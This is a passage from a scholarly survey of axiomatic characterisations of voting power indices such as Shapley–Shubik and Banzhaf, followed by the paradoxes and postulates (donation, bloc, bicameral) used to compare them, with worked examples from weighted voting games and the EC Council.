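The axiom is harder to justify for shares of a prize (P-power). Under u<sub>ABC</sub>, B starts with a third of the prize and becomes superfluous. Under u<sub>AB</sub>, B starts with half and then has to compete with C for A's support. The idea of bargaining gives no reason why B's loss should be the same in both cases, unless one already accepts a model such as Shapley and Shubik's random order. Efficiency, by contrast, is natural for a prize but unmotivated for influence. Dubey's theorem needs both axioms, so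 neither notion of power justifies all of its premises. This seems a stronger objection than the complaint that the equation is obscure.

### Three ways to single out the Banzhaf measure

In *Mathematical Properties of the Banzhaf Power Index*, Dubey and Shapley kept symmetry, the null player property and the transfer axiom. They replaced efficiency with the requirement that the voters' values add up to the number of critical positions in the game, counting a coalition once for each of its critical members. The only index that satisfies these conditions is the raw Banzhaf count, and dividing it by 2<sup>n−1</sup> gives the Penrose–Banzhaf measure.

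The proof works as before. In u<sub>AB</sub>, A and B are both critical in AB and in ABC, which makes four critical positions, so each gets 2. In u<sub>ABC</sub> there are three critical positions, one for each voter. For [3; 2, 1, 1] the transfer axiom gives (2, 2, 0) + (2, 0, 2) − (1, 1, 1) = (3, 1, 1), and dividing by 4 gives 3/4, 1/4 and 1/4. Someone who doubts that power should be measured by counting critical positions will not accept an axiom that fixes the total by counting them.

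Ehud Lehrer's *An axiomatization of the Banzhaf value* (1988) uses a condition about mergers that does not mention critical positions. When two players merge into one, so that they always act together, the merged player's value must equal the sum of their two values before the merger. Lehrer combines this condition with symmetry, transfer and the dummy axiom, which gives null players 0 and a dictator, who decides alone, 1.

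Under Lehrer's condition, if the two members of a unanimous committee merge, they become a dictator with value 1, so each must have had 1/2. If two members of a unanimous committee of three merge, they become one member of a committee of two, with value 1/2, so each must have had 1/4. A member of a unanimous committee of t voters therefore gets 1/2<sup>t−1</sup>. The transfer axiom then determines the values in all other games, and (1/2, 1/2, 0) + (1/2, 0, 1/2) − (1/4, 1/4, 1/4) is again (3/4, 1/4, 1/4). No symmetric and efficient index can meet Lehrer's condition, because it would give two of three unanimous voters a total of 2/3 before they merge and 1/2 afterward.

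Felsenthal and Machover's objection to adding up the influence of a bloc's members also applies here. The condition is a notable property of the Banzhaf measure, but it is less clear why a measure of influence should have it.

Dubey, Einy and Haimanko consider two-tier voting, in which each district sends a delegate to a council. Under their key axiom, composition, a voter's power in the whole system is the voter's power in the district multiplied by the delegate's power in the council. Composition, positivity and the transfer axiom together determine the Banzhaf measure, with no need to assume symmetry separately.

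Suppose a council of three delegates decides by majority. One delegate represents a district of three voters who also decide by majority, and the other two represent one voter each. If every voter votes by coin toss, a voter in the large district decides the district's position with probability 1/2, and its delegate decides the council's vote with probability 1/2, so the voter decides the outcome with probability 1/4. Multiplying is correct because each district is as likely to vote yes as no. The Shapley–Shubik index gives the voter 1/3 within the district and the delegate 1/3 within the council, a product of 1/9, but it gives the voter 2/15 in the whole system.

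For measuring influence in federations or indirect elections, this is the most persuasive of the Banzhaf theorems, because its axiom has a meaning independent of the formula. Haimanko's *Composition independence in compound games* (2019) uses a related condition, that a voter's power must not depend on the rules inside other districts, and combines it with transfer, positivity, symmetry, the dummy axiom and a mild requirement related to efficiency. In the example, each lone voter has a Shapley–Shubik value of 3/10, but it would be 1/3 if the large district also had only one voter. The Penrose–Banzhaf value is 1/2 in both cases.

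### Indices that count minimal winning coalitions

John Deegan and Edward Packel characterised their index in 1978, and Holler and Packel did the same for the Public Good Index in 1983. Both theorems keep symmetry, efficiency and the null player property, so they give the same values on unanimity games as Dubey's proof, but they combine those values differently.

Both apply to mergeable games. Two simple games are mergeable if no minimal winning coalition of one contains or equals a minimal winning coalition of the other, so their union keeps all the minimal winning coalitions of both. The games u<sub>AB</sub> and u<sub>AC</sub> are mergeable, but u<sub>AB</sub> and u<sub>ABC</sub> are not, because ABC contains AB.

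Let m(v) be the number of minimal winning coalitions in v. Deegan and Packel's axiom requires that for mergeable games

$$g(v \vee w)=\frac{m(v)\,g(v)+m(w)\,g(w)}{m(v)+m(w)}$$

so the value of the union is an average in which each minimal winning coalition has the same weight. Holler and Packel's axiom, as Kurz (2021), in *The Public Good index for games with several levels*, states it, concerns the raw count of minimal winning coalitions that contain a voter. For mergeable games the counts add up. In terms of shares this is again an average, but with each minimal winning coalition weighted by its number of members.

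The four property owners show the difference. If they are labeled A, B, C and D from largest to smallest, the minimal winning coalitions are AB and ACD. The axioms start from the same two vectors, (1/2, 1/2, 0, 0) for AB and (1/3, 0, 1/3, 1/3) for ACD.

| Index | How the two vectors combine | A, B, C, D (per cent) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shapley–Shubik | Add them and subtract 1/4 for each voter | 58.3, 25.0, 8.3, 8.3 |
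| Deegan–Packel | Average them with weights 1/2 and 1/2 | 41.7, 25.0, 16.7, 16.7 |
| Public Good | Average them with weights 2/5 and 3/5 | 40.0, 20.0, 20.0, 20.0 |

The weights come from the model behind each index. Deegan and Packel assumed that all minimal winning coalitions are equally likely, and their axiom expresses the same assumption as a rule for unions. They later dropped this assumption in *An Axiomated Family of Power Indices for Simple n-Person Games*, which lets the probabilities vary and gives axioms for the resulting family of indices. If the axioms can always be changed to match the probabilities, they do not show which probabilities are right.

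Stefan Napel later completed Holler and Packel's theorem by showing that its axioms are independent. In 2007 he and Haradau gave a different characterisation, which Kurz describes. It uses a potential, which assigns each game a number, and a voter's value is the amount by which that number falls when the voter leaves. For the raw Public Good Index, the potential is the number of minimal winning coalitions. The property owners' game has two such coalitions. Neither remains if A leaves, and one remains if B, C or D leaves, so the values for A, B, C and D are 2, 1, 1 and 1.

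The Shapley value also has a potential, so having one does not single out the index. A second condition does, namely that the values add up to the total number of memberships in minimal winning coalitions, which is 5 here. As in Dubey and Shapley's theorem, the axiom on the total already contains the count that defines the index.

### One axiom between Shapley–Shubik and Banzhaf

The theorems so far make it hard to compare indices because several assumptions change at once from one theorem to the next. *Shapley-Shubik and Banzhaf Indices Revisited* (Laruelle and Valenciano, 2001) arranges the axioms so that the two indices differ in only one. It covers simple games in which any two winning coalitions share a member, and examines what happens when a minimal winning coalition stops winning.

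The Shapley–Shubik and Banzhaf indices both treat voters without regard to their names and give null players less power than everyone else. Both also satisfy symmetric gain-loss, which requires that when a minimal winning coalition is made losing, the change affects all its members equally and all voters outside it equally. They differ in one further axiom, which requires the members' total loss to equal the outsiders' total gain for Shapley–Shubik, and the average loss to equal the average gain for Banzhaf.

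When AC stops winning in [3; 2, 1, 1], the Shapley–Shubik values of A and C fall by 1/6 each and B's rises by 1/3, so the total loss equals the total gain. The Penrose–Banzhaf values of A and C fall by 1/4 each and B's rises by 1/4, so the average loss equals the average gain. These axioms determine an index up to the choice of a zero and a unit, which Laruelle and Valenciano fix by convention.

Arranging the axioms this way makes the choice clearer than comparing the formulas directly. Equal totals mean that power moves between voters without changing in amount, which suits a view of power as a prize to be divided. If the averages are equal instead, a coalition's defeat matters as much to an outsider as to a member, on average, which suits a view of power as a count of decisive votes. A reader who accepts the shared axioms only has to decide what power is.

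Malawski independently proposed the condition of equal effects, calling it the uniform transfer property. Together with symmetry, the null player property and the assumption that values add up to 1, it characterises the Shapley–Shubik index on all simple games, including those in which two separate groups can each win. The normalised Banzhaf index fails this condition. When AC starts winning alongside AB, the index gives A 1/10 more and C 1/5 more, although the rule change involves both in the same way.

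### Weaker conditions in place of efficiency

Efficiency drew the most criticism, and several theorists have tried to characterise the Shapley–Shubik index without it. *Characterization of the Shapley-Shubik Power Index Without the Efficiency Axiom* (Einy and Haimanko, 2011) replaces it with a gain-loss axiom, which requires that if a voter has more power under one rule than under another, at least one other voter has less. The axiom doesn't specify who loses or how much. Together with transfer, symmetry and the null player property, it gives the Shapley–Shubik index multiplied by a constant, which the dummy axiom sets to 1.

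In the proof, the weaker axiom matters most for rules that give everybody one vote and differ only in the number of votes needed. Symmetry makes all voters equally powerful under each such rule. If they were more powerful under one of these rules than under another, everybody would gain and nobody would lose, which the axiom forbids. Each voter's power must therefore be the same under all of these rules.

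Machover compares two committees of seven, one deciding by unanimity and the other by majority. Changing from unanimity to majority gives all seven members more influence, which the gain-loss axiom rules out. The axiom is logically weaker than efficiency, but anyone who rejects efficiency because everyone's influence can grow has the same reason to reject gain-loss.

Other conditions can be substituted at the same point. In 1977 Alvin Roth treated an index as a player's preferences over games. He assumed that a player is indifferent between being one of t members of a unanimous committee and entering a lottery that makes the player dictator with probability 1/t and otherwise gives the player no power. In 2024 Chen and colleagues required an index to treat all rules alike if the same voters matter in them and have equal roles.

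*On subgame consistency of the Shapley-Shubik power index* (Haimanko, 2025) singles out that index without assuming efficiency or symmetry. It assumes only transfer, the dummy axiom and a condition on what happens when one voter becomes inactive. The condition concerns rules with no blocker, where any one voter can drop out and the others can still pass proposals. A voter's power in the full rule must equal the average of that voter's power over all the rules that remain when one voter drops out, with each voter equally likely to drop out. The theorem needs this equation to hold for only one suitable rule for each voter in each group of two or more.

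In a committee of three that decides by majority, if one member drops out, the other two must agree to pass a proposal. A member's Shapley–Shubik value is 1/2 if either of the others drops out and 0 if the member does. The average over these three cases is 1/3, which is also the member's value in the full committee. The Penrose–Banzhaf measure gives the same values in the smaller committees, so its average is also 1/3, but it gives 1/2 in the full committee and so fails the condition.

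The result depends on counting the case in which the member is absent. Averaging only over the absence of others gives 1/2, so in this example the Penrose–Banzhaf measure passes and the Shapley–Shubik index fails. Haimanko defends his average as the power a voter can expect before anyone knows who will be inactive. That is coherent, but he means the condition as one that an index of influence might reasonably satisfy, and it seems at least as natural to ask how other people's absence affects one's influence.

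The rules used to test his condition must also have what he calls an essential support, meaning that the unanimity game of all the voters who matter does not cancel out of the formula in Dubey's proof. It does cancel in [4; 3, 2, 1, 1], so that rule cannot be used. Haimanko concedes that this requirement "lacks an obvious intuitive interpretation", but shows that the theorem fails without it when there are four or more voters.

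### Self-duality in place of part of the transfer axiom

*Self-Duality and Transfer in Voting Games* (Abe 2026) weakens the transfer axiom instead. Every simple game has a dual, in which a coalition wins exactly when it can block in the original game, meaning that the remaining voters could not win. In [3; 2, 1, 1], the minimal blocking coalitions are {A} and {B, C}, so the dual is the weighted game [2; 2, 1, 1]. Self-duality requires each voter to have the same power in both games.

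Abe keeps efficiency, the null player property and equal treatment, which gives voters with identical roles the same power, but requires the transfer equation only for pairs of games without a blocker. These axioms still single out the Shapley–Shubik index. Every simple game has no blocker, is the dual of a game without one, or has a dictator. Taking the dual swaps unions and intersections, so self-duality extends the transfer equation from games without a blocker to their duals. Efficiency and the null player property determine the index for games with a dictator.

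In [3; 2, 1, 1], A is a blocker, so the restricted axiom does not apply directly. The dual is the intersection of two rules without blockers, "A or B suffices" and "A or C suffices", and their union is the rule under which any one voter suffices. The other axioms determine the values of these three rules, and the restricted axiom then gives (2/3, 1/6, 1/6) for the dual. By self-duality, [3; 2, 1, 1] has the same values.

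Self-duality rules out several indices. The Public Good Index gives A 1/2 in [3; 2, 1, 1] and 1/3 in the dual, and the Johnston index gives A 2/3 and 3/4 respectively. The Deegan–Packel index gives A 1/2 in both, but for the property owners it gives A 5/12 in the original game and 1/3 in the dual. The Shapley–Shubik index and both forms of the Banzhaf index satisfy it.

Whether an index should be self-dual depends on whether blocking a proposal and passing one are the same kind of power. Coleman measured the power to prevent action separately from the power to initiate it, and A's two values swap in the dual of [3; 2, 1, 1]. Someone who cares about that difference has no reason to accept self-duality. Abe's theorem therefore replaces part of a condition that Felsenthal and Machover doubted with self-duality, which Coleman's measures violate.

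### What a proof of independence shows

Axioms are independent if none of them follows from the others. To prove this, one drops each axiom in turn and finds a function other than the index that satisfies the rest. Abe does this for his five axioms, with n voters.

| Axiom dropped | Function that satisfies the other four |
| --- | --- |
| Efficiency | Half the Shapley–Shubik value for everybody |
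| Equal treatment | The average of being decisive in one fixed order of voters and in the reverse order |
| Null player property | 1/n for every voter in every game |
| Self-duality | The Shapley–Shubik index, except in one game, where everybody gets 1/n |
| Restricted transfer | The Shapley–Shubik index, except in that game and its dual, where everybody gets 1/n |

In the exceptional game, a coalition wins exactly when it contains voter 1 and at least one other voter. With three voters, A, B and C, this is [3; 2, 1, 1]. Without the restricted transfer axiom, an index may therefore give A, a blocker, one third of the power, the same as B and C, and still agree with Shapley–Shubik in almost every other game.

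An independence proof shows that no axiom in the list is superfluous, so a critic can avoid the conclusion by rejecting any one of them. But nobody would propose most of the functions used in such a proof as measures of power, so it does not show that a sensible rival exists. For Dubey's theorem, sensible rivals do exist if the transfer axiom is dropped, since the normalised Banzhaf, Johnston, Deegan–Packel and Public Good indices all satisfy the remaining axioms.

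### Are the selecting axioms made to order?

Kaniovski and Kurz list an axiomatisation among the usual criteria for choosing an index. Kurz was more sceptical in his own 2018 comment. He thinks most characterisations contain one axiom that is less convincing than the others and looks constructed to obtain the theorem. He takes the size of the literature as a sign that finding some axioms for a given index is not very hard. He also thinks that starting from an index and searching for axioms is the wrong direction, and that the lack of a characterisation should not count against a reasonable index.

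A theorem can single out an index without giving any reason to use it. Einy and Haimanko show that an index with symmetry, the null player property and the transfer axiom is determined by n numbers, which are the power of a member of a unanimous committee of each size from 1 to n. Any n numbers give such an index. For a committee of t, the Shapley–Shubik index gives each member 1/t and the Penrose–Banzhaf measure gives 1/2<sup>t−1</sup>. Someone who prefers 1/t<sup>2</sup> could add that value as a fourth axiom. The four axioms would be independent and would validly characterise an index that gives A 7/18 and B and C 5/36 each in [3; 2, 1, 1].

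The selecting axioms in published theorems differ in how much they add to such a stipulation. Dubey and Shapley's total and the averages for mergeable games add very little, since they restate the count or the model the index came from. Composition and the balance of gains and losses add more, because one can understand and dispute them without knowing the formula. Einy and Haimanko note that an "ad-hoc requirement" on equal-vote rules could replace their gain-loss axiom, but they prefer gain-loss because it has more aesthetic appeal.

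Kurz, Issofa Moyouwou and Hilaire Touyem have since extended the Shapley–Shubik index to decisions on a continuous scale, such as a tax rate. *An Axiomatization of the Shapley-Shubik Index for Interval Decisions* reports that the classical axioms no longer suffice to single out the index, and adds one modelled on symmetric gain-loss. Kurz, Moyouwou and Touyem (2020), in *Axiomatizations for the Shapley-Shubik power index for games with several levels*, reach a similar result with a different extra axiom. The building blocks in their setting are rules that give a proposal either no support or full support. Unions and intersections of such rules never produce an outcome in between, so the transfer axiom cannot extend values from them to the remaining rules.

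Kurz names H. Peyton Young's 1985 theorem as an exception to his complaint. Young replaced additivity and the null player property with the condition that a player's value must not fall if the game changes so that the player's contribution to every coalition rises or stays the same. Together with symmetry and efficiency, this condition singles out the Shapley value. It is easy to accept and does not look like part of Shapley's formula.

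Young's theorem concerns all cooperative games, however, and its uniqueness result does not automatically carry over to voting rules. There are 18 simple games with three voters, and on these the normalised Banzhaf index also satisfies all of Young's conditions, so the one selecting axiom that Kurz finds convincing does not single out one index there. In a simple game, a voter's contributions are just the list of coalitions in which that voter is critical. Apart from relabelling and null players, the only list that occurs in two different three-voter games is that of B in [3; 2, 1, 1], who is critical only in AB. The same is true of B in [2; 1, 1, 2]. The normalised Banzhaf index gives B 1/5 in both games, and a longer list never brings a smaller share.

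### What a uniqueness theorem can justify

A characterisation proves that only one index satisfies a given list of conditions, so anyone who rejects the index must reject at least one of the conditions. Laruelle and Valenciano reduce the disagreement between the Shapley–Shubik and Banzhaf indices to one axiom, and Einy and Haimanko's proof reduces it to the power of a member of a unanimous committee. Neither result shows which index is right. Each of the other indices is the unique solution to a different list of conditions, so uniqueness does not make them inconsistent, contrary to what Shapley and Shubik thought.

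Axioms can also be useful when they don't single out one index. Kurz describes a procedure that starts from a practical problem, identifies the axioms the problem imposes, and eliminates the indices that violate them. Researchers have used this procedure to choose a rule for dividing damages among cartel members. The procedure needs many simple, well-justified axioms and may well leave several candidates.

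Finally, a theorem can connect conditions that looked unrelated. Malawski based his uniform transfer property partly on the donation postulate, under which a voter who gives weight to another must not gain power. When a single coalition stops winning, its members lose something and the outsiders gain it, so any member can be seen as a donor to any outsider. He proved that every index with the uniform transfer property also satisfies the donation postulate, so anyone who accepts the property does not need to argue for the postulate separately.

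## 1974 to 1998: paradoxes of voting power and the postulates drawn from them

The donation postulate came out of a search for paradoxes that ran alongside work on the uniqueness theorems. From the mid-1970s, the political scientist Steven Brams and others calculated power indices for particular voting bodies and looked for results that seemed absurd, which they called paradoxes. Other theorists turned some of these into postulates. That is justified only if the absurdity comes from the index, but it may come from the voting rule or from a mistaken expectation about power.

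### Members who quarrel and members who unite

Kilgour (1974), in *A Shapley Value for Cooperative Games with Quarrelling*, studied players who refuse to join the same coalition. A year later Brams described the paradox of quarrelling members, in which two voters gain power by refusing to vote together.

The effect appears in [3; 2, 1, 1] if B and C quarrel. The coalition ABC can then no longer form, which leaves AB and AC as the winning coalitions. A is critical in both, and B and C in one each, so the normalised Banzhaf index gives B and C 1/4 each instead of 1/5. B's Shapley–Shubik index also rises, from 1/6 to 1/4, if one discards the two orders in which B and C both join before A.

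B's share rises because the total shrinks, not because B has become more influential. B is critical in exactly one coalition, AB, before and after the quarrel, and only A's count falls, from three to two. Felsenthal and Machover also objected that removing coalitions doesn't always leave a voting rule. Here AB wins and ABC loses, so an extra supporter defeats the proposal, which no simple game allows.

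Laruelle and Valenciano describe a formulation that avoids this problem. If C quarrels with B, the new rule counts C's vote as the opposite of B's, whatever C does. In [3; 2, 1, 1], either B's or C's vote then always counts on A's side, so A alone decides the outcome and B's power falls to zero. The paradox disappears in this game when the quarrel is written as a proper voting rule.

Brams also expected a bloc of voters to have at least as much power as its members had separately, and called the opposite result the paradox of size. It occurs easily, for example in a committee of ten that decides unanimously. Two members together have a Shapley–Shubik value of 2/10, but if they merge, they become one member of nine and have 1/9. This is hardly surprising, because each of the two had a veto before, and the bloc has only one.

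Felsenthal and Machover called the idea that the whole is at least the sum of its parts "no argument at all but a mere saying". The idea is also false for influence. In a committee of three that decides by majority, each member has a Penrose–Banzhaf value of 1/2, so the three values add up to 3/2. But a bloc of all three is a dictator with a value of 1, the highest possible because the value is a probability.

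### Luxembourg gains from enlargement

Brams and Affuso (1976), in *Power and size*, described a paradox in which some old members of a voting body gain power when new members are admitted, even though the old members' share of the votes falls. They found cases in the US Electoral College, when new states joined the Union, and in the Council of Ministers of the European Community.

In 1958 the Council used the rule [12; 4, 4, 4, 2, 2, 1]. France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. Luxembourg's vote could matter only if the other supporters of a proposal had exactly eleven votes. The other members all had even numbers of votes, so their total could never be eleven, and Luxembourg was a null player.

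Britain, Denmark and Ireland joined in 1973, and the rule became [41; 10, 10, 10, 10, 5, 5, 3, 3, 2]. Luxembourg, now with two votes, was critical when the other states in favour had 39 or 40 votes. No combination of the other states had 39, and five had 40: the four largest together, or any three of them with Belgium and the Netherlands.

| Luxembourg | 1958 | 1973 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of the votes | 5.9% | 3.4% |
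| Quota as a share of all votes | 70.6% | 70.7% |
| Penrose–Banzhaf measure | 0 | 5/256 |
| Normalised Banzhaf index | 0 | 5/317 |
| Shapley–Shubik index | 0 | 1/105 |

Any sensible index gives this result. The null player property requires a value of zero for Luxembourg in 1958, and any index that gives some power to every voter who can affect the outcome must give Luxembourg a positive value for 1973. Joseph Raanan proved in 1976 that the paradox arises for every index that satisfies four reasonable axioms. The result therefore comes from the two voting rules, and Felsenthal and Machover did not regard it as paradoxical.

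Luxembourg's case depends on odd and even numbers, but a new member can also increase an existing member's power by giving it another possible partner. Suppose A has two votes, B has one, and a proposal needs more than 70 per cent of all votes. Both must agree, so each has half the power. Now C joins with one vote. The quota is still three votes, and the rule is [3; 2, 1, 1]. A's share of the votes has fallen from two thirds to a half, but its Shapley–Shubik value has risen from 1/2 to 2/3 and its Penrose–Banzhaf value from 1/2 to 3/4. Before C joined, B could block anything A wanted, but now A can pass a proposal with C instead.

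### Less weight and more power

In the paradox of redistribution, a voter can lose votes and gain power even when no new member joins. *The inevitability of the "paradox of redistribution"* (Fischer and Schotter, 1978) starts with three voters who hold 55, 35 and 10 per cent of the votes when a proposal needs more than 70 per cent. The first two must agree, and the third is a null player. If the shares become 50, 25 and 25, the first voter has fewer votes but needs only one of the other two. Its normalised Banzhaf value rises from 1/2 to 3/5, and its Shapley–Shubik value from 1/2 to 2/3.

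They proved that a voter can lose votes and gain power in any voting body of six or more members under the normalised Banzhaf index, and of seven or more under the Shapley–Shubik index, whatever the quota and the initial weights. In a body of six, the weakest voter has at most a sixth of the power. The votes can always be rearranged so that this voter has at least a fifth, the Banzhaf value of B in [3; 2, 1, 1], however few votes it keeps. B's Shapley–Shubik value is only a sixth, so the argument for that index needs a seventh member.

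Fischer and Schotter give an example with eight voters, a quota of 70 per cent and a voter with 1 per cent of the votes. If one other voter has 69.25 per cent, another has 29.25, and the remaining five have 0.1 each, the voter with 1 per cent can lift the largest past the quota, as the voter with 29.25 can, but the five smallest together cannot. The voters with 1 and 29.25 per cent therefore have the same role.

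To see how often the paradox occurs, Fischer and Schotter drew pairs of random weight distributions. With six voters and simple majority, at least one voter lost weight and gained normalised Banzhaf power, or the reverse, in about 30 per cent of the pairs. This figure probably overstates the risk, because real reforms rarely replace one distribution with an unrelated one. But they also report a planned redistribution of votes at the International Monetary Fund in which 38 countries lost weight and gained Banzhaf power. That plan also raised the quota from 80 to 85 per cent, so it is hard to say how much the change in votes alone contributed.

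Felsenthal and Machover argued that when a redistribution involves several transfers, a voter who gives up votes may gain from somebody else's transfer. This happens in the example with 55, 35 and 10 per cent, where the third voter receives 5 points from the first voter and 10 from the second. After the first transfer the shares are 50, 35 and 15, and the first voter still needs the second, so nobody's power has changed. The first voter gains only when the second gives up votes as well.

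Some of the gains in these examples also depend on which index is used. In another of Fischer and Schotter's examples, with four voters and a quota of 60 per cent, one voter's share of the votes falls from 20.2 to 18.7 per cent. Its normalised Banzhaf value rises from 1/6 to 1/5, while its Shapley–Shubik value stays at 1/6. The voter has two critical positions before and after the change, but the four voters' total falls from twelve to ten. Unlike Luxembourg's gain, this one depends on dividing by the total.

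### The donation postulate

Felsenthal and Machover (1995) reviewed this literature in *Postulates and Paradoxes of Relative Voting Power* and concluded that most of the paradoxes were paradoxical only in a weak sense, if at all. They called three crippling. One was the already known paradox of weighted voting, in which a voter with more votes has less power than a voter with fewer. They introduced the other two, the donation paradox and the bloc paradox.

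The donation postulate is what remains of the paradox of redistribution when there is only one transfer. Take a weighted game v = [q; w<sub>1</sub>, ..., w<sub>n</sub>], and let voter i give some weight λ to voter j, where λ is greater than 0 and at most w<sub>i</sub>. The quota and all other weights stay the same, which gives a new game v′. The postulate requires

$$g_i(v') \le g_i(v)$$

so the donor must not gain power.

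When i gives weight to j, a coalition containing both weighs the same as before, but its members other than i weigh more, because they include j. A coalition containing i but not j weighs less, while its members other than i weigh the same. In both cases, i is critical after the donation only if it was critical before. Any measure that adds up a voter's critical positions, with weights that depend only on coalition size, therefore satisfies the postulate. The Shapley–Shubik index and the Penrose–Banzhaf measure are both of this kind.

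The normalised Banzhaf index does not satisfy it, because the donation also changes the total that the index divides by. In [8; 5, 3, 1, 1, 1], with voters A to E, A is critical in nine coalitions: the eight that contain both A and B, and ACDE. B is critical in the seven that contain A, B and at most two of C, D and E. C, D and E are each critical only in ACDE. The total is 19, so A's share is 9/19, or 47.4 per cent.

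Now A gives one vote to B, which makes the rule [8; 4, 4, 1, 1, 1]. The coalition ACDE has only seven votes and loses, so a proposal passes only if A and B both support it. A and B have eight critical positions each, and the other voters have none. A's share is 8/16, or 50 per cent. A has gained in the index by giving away a vote, although its chance of deciding the outcome has fallen from 9/16 to 8/16. Its share rose because C, D and E lost their critical positions, which reduced the total.

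The new rule makes A and B equal partners, so every index gives A one half. An index violates the postulate here if it gave A less than one half before the donation.

| Measure | A before the donation | A after it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Penrose–Banzhaf | 0.563 | 0.500 |
| Shapley–Shubik | 0.550 | 0.500 |
| Johnston | 0.528 | 0.500 |
| Normalised Banzhaf | 0.474 | 0.500 |
| Deegan–Packel | 0.375 | 0.500 |
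| Public Good | 0.333 | 0.500 |

The Johnston index passes this particular test, but Felsenthal and Machover showed that it suffers from the donation paradox in other games.

### The bloc postulate

The bloc postulate replaces the paradox of size with a more modest demand. If voter i takes over the vote of voter j, who is not a null player, the bloc must have at least as much power as i had alone. Writing v<sub>ij</sub> for the game in which the two act as one voter, the condition is

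$$g_{ij}(v_{ij}) \ge g_i(v)$$

Holler and Napel's *Monotonicity of Power and Power Measures* states a stricter version, which requires the bloc to have more power than i had. *A Recursive Measure of Voting Power that Satisfies Reasonable Postulates* (2021) supports the weaker version by arguing that a bloc can do everything its strongest member could do. No similar argument supports comparing the bloc's power with the sum of its members' powers.

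The normalised Banzhaf index fails here too. In [11; 6, 5, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1], the voter with six votes has 33 of the 69 critical positions, or 47.8 per cent. If that voter annexes one of the small voters, the rule becomes [11; 7, 5, 1, 1, 1, 1], and the enlarged voter has 17 of the 36 critical positions, or 47.2 per cent, even though its chance of deciding the outcome has risen from 33/64 to 34/64.

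The three crippling paradoxes are closely related. *A Recursive Measure of Voting Power that Satisfies Reasonable Postulates* cites Felsenthal and Machover for the result that a measure satisfying the donation postulate also satisfies the bloc postulate and never ranks a heavier voter below a lighter one. In a weighted game, suppose a voter who has annexed another's votes hands them back. This is a donation, so the voter cannot gain power from it, and the bloc must have been at least as powerful as the voter alone. Now suppose a voter with five votes gives two to a voter with three. They have swapped weights, so by symmetry the donor now has the power the other voter had before. By the donation postulate the donor has not gained power, so the lighter voter was no more powerful than the heavier one.

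The donation postulate is thus the most demanding of the three, since an index that fails either of the others must fail it too. In the annexation example, the voter with seven votes raises its normalised Banzhaf share from 17/36 to 33/69 by giving one vote back.

Whether voters should unite is a separate question. Felsenthal and Machover (2002), in *The whole and the sum of its parts*, distinguish blocs imposed by annexation from blocs formed voluntarily, and ask when each is advantageous under the two notions of power. A voter who annexes another need only compare the bloc's power with the power that voter had alone. If power is an expected share of a prize, voluntary partners have to divide what the bloc gets, so the right comparison for them is the sum of their separate powers after all. The two members of the unanimous committee of ten would then do better to stay apart, and an index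 that shows this is useful to them.

### The bicameral postulate

In 1998 Felsenthal, Machover and Zwicker proposed a test that had nothing to do with transfers or mergers. Many parliaments have two chambers, and a bill must pass both. Suppose the chambers have no members in common and use the rules v and w, and write v ⊗ w for the rule of the whole parliament. The bicameral postulate requires that for any two voters i and j of the first chamber who are not null players

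$$\frac{g_i(v\otimes w)}{g_j(v\otimes w)}=\frac{g_i(v)}{g_j(v)}$$

The second chamber may reduce everybody's power in the first, but it must do so in the same proportion.

For influence, the reason is easy to see. A member of the first chamber decides the fate of a bill only if that member decides the first chamber's vote and the second chamber passes the bill. If the chambers vote independently, one multiplies the two probabilities:

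$$PB_i(v\otimes w)=PB_i(v)\cdot\frac{\text{number of winning coalitions in } w}{\text{number of all coalitions in } w}$$

The second factor is Coleman's power to act, applied to the second chamber. It is the same for every member of the first chamber, so it cancels out of the ratio. The Penrose–Banzhaf measure therefore satisfies the postulate, as does the normalised Banzhaf index, which has the same ratios.

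The Shapley–Shubik index does not preserve the ratio between two members' power when a second chamber is added. Kaniovski and Kurz use an example from Felsenthal and Machover in which the first chamber, with members A, B and C, is [3; 2, 1, 1] and the second consists of one person, whose consent every bill needs. In the first chamber alone, A's Shapley–Shubik value is four times B's (2/3 against 1/6). In the whole parliament, A and the person in the second chamber each have 5/12, while B and C each have 1/12, so A's value is five times B's. The Banzhaf ratio is 3 in both cases, and the Johnston ratio falls from 4 to 3.5. When the second chamber has a single member, the condition that the ratio stay the same is known as the added-blocker postulate, which later authors have studied separately.

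The Shapley–Shubik index can also reverse the order of two voters when their chamber is joined to another, which seems more serious than changing the ratio of their power. Suppose one chamber has eight members, X, Y and six others, one of whom is P. A proposal passes the first chamber if X and P support it, or if Y and at least four of the six do. The second chamber has two members, who must both agree.

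| | X | Y |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shapley–Shubik, first chamber alone | 0.226 | 0.155 |
| Shapley–Shubik, both chambers | 0.067 | 0.071 |
| Penrose–Banzhaf, first chamber alone | 0.375 | 0.219 |
| Penrose–Banzhaf, both chambers | 0.094 | 0.055 |

X is clearly ahead of Y in the first chamber but slightly behind in the parliament as a whole. This happens because voters join in random order, and nobody in the first chamber can complete a winning coalition until both members of the second have joined. The deciding moment therefore tends to come later, when more of the six others are already there. This helps Y, who needs four of them, more than X, who needs only P.

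Whether a reversal like this matters depends on what the index measures. If power is influence, the reversal is a serious fault in the index, since the second chamber votes on the bill without regard to who supported it in the first. If power is a share of a prize, the objection is weaker. Two more people must now receive a share, and no general principle of bargaining requires everyone else's share to shrink by the same proportion.

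### Which indices pass

The table gives the results for the six measures. A measure passes only if it satisfies the postulate in every game.

| Measure | Weighted voting | Donation | Bloc | Bicameral |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Penrose–Banzhaf | passes | passes | passes | passes |
| Normalised Banzhaf | passes | fails | fails | passes |
| Shapley–Shubik | passes | passes | passes | fails |
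| Johnston | passes | fails | fails | fails |
| Deegan–Packel | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| Public Good | fails | fails | fails | passes |

The first three columns follow Felsenthal and Machover (1995) for the normalised Banzhaf, Shapley–Shubik, Johnston and Deegan–Packel indices, and Holler and Napel for the Penrose–Banzhaf measure and the Public Good Index. In *Detection of Paradoxes of Power Indices for Simple Games*, Freixas and Molinero (2010) studied how often the failures occur in weighted games. They left out the Shapley–Shubik index because it satisfies all three postulates.

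The entry for the Public Good Index under the bicameral postulate differs from part of the literature. Felsenthal, Machover and Zwicker concluded that only the Banzhaf measure passes, and Kaniovski and Kurz do not credit the Public Good Index with the property either. But the index's definition implies that it passes. A minimal winning coalition of the whole parliament consists of one minimal winning coalition from each chamber, so the number that contain voter i is the number in i's own chamber that contain i, multiplied by the total number in the other chamber. That total is the same for all of i's colleagues, so it cancels when their power is compared, as the corresponding factor does for the Banzhaf measure.

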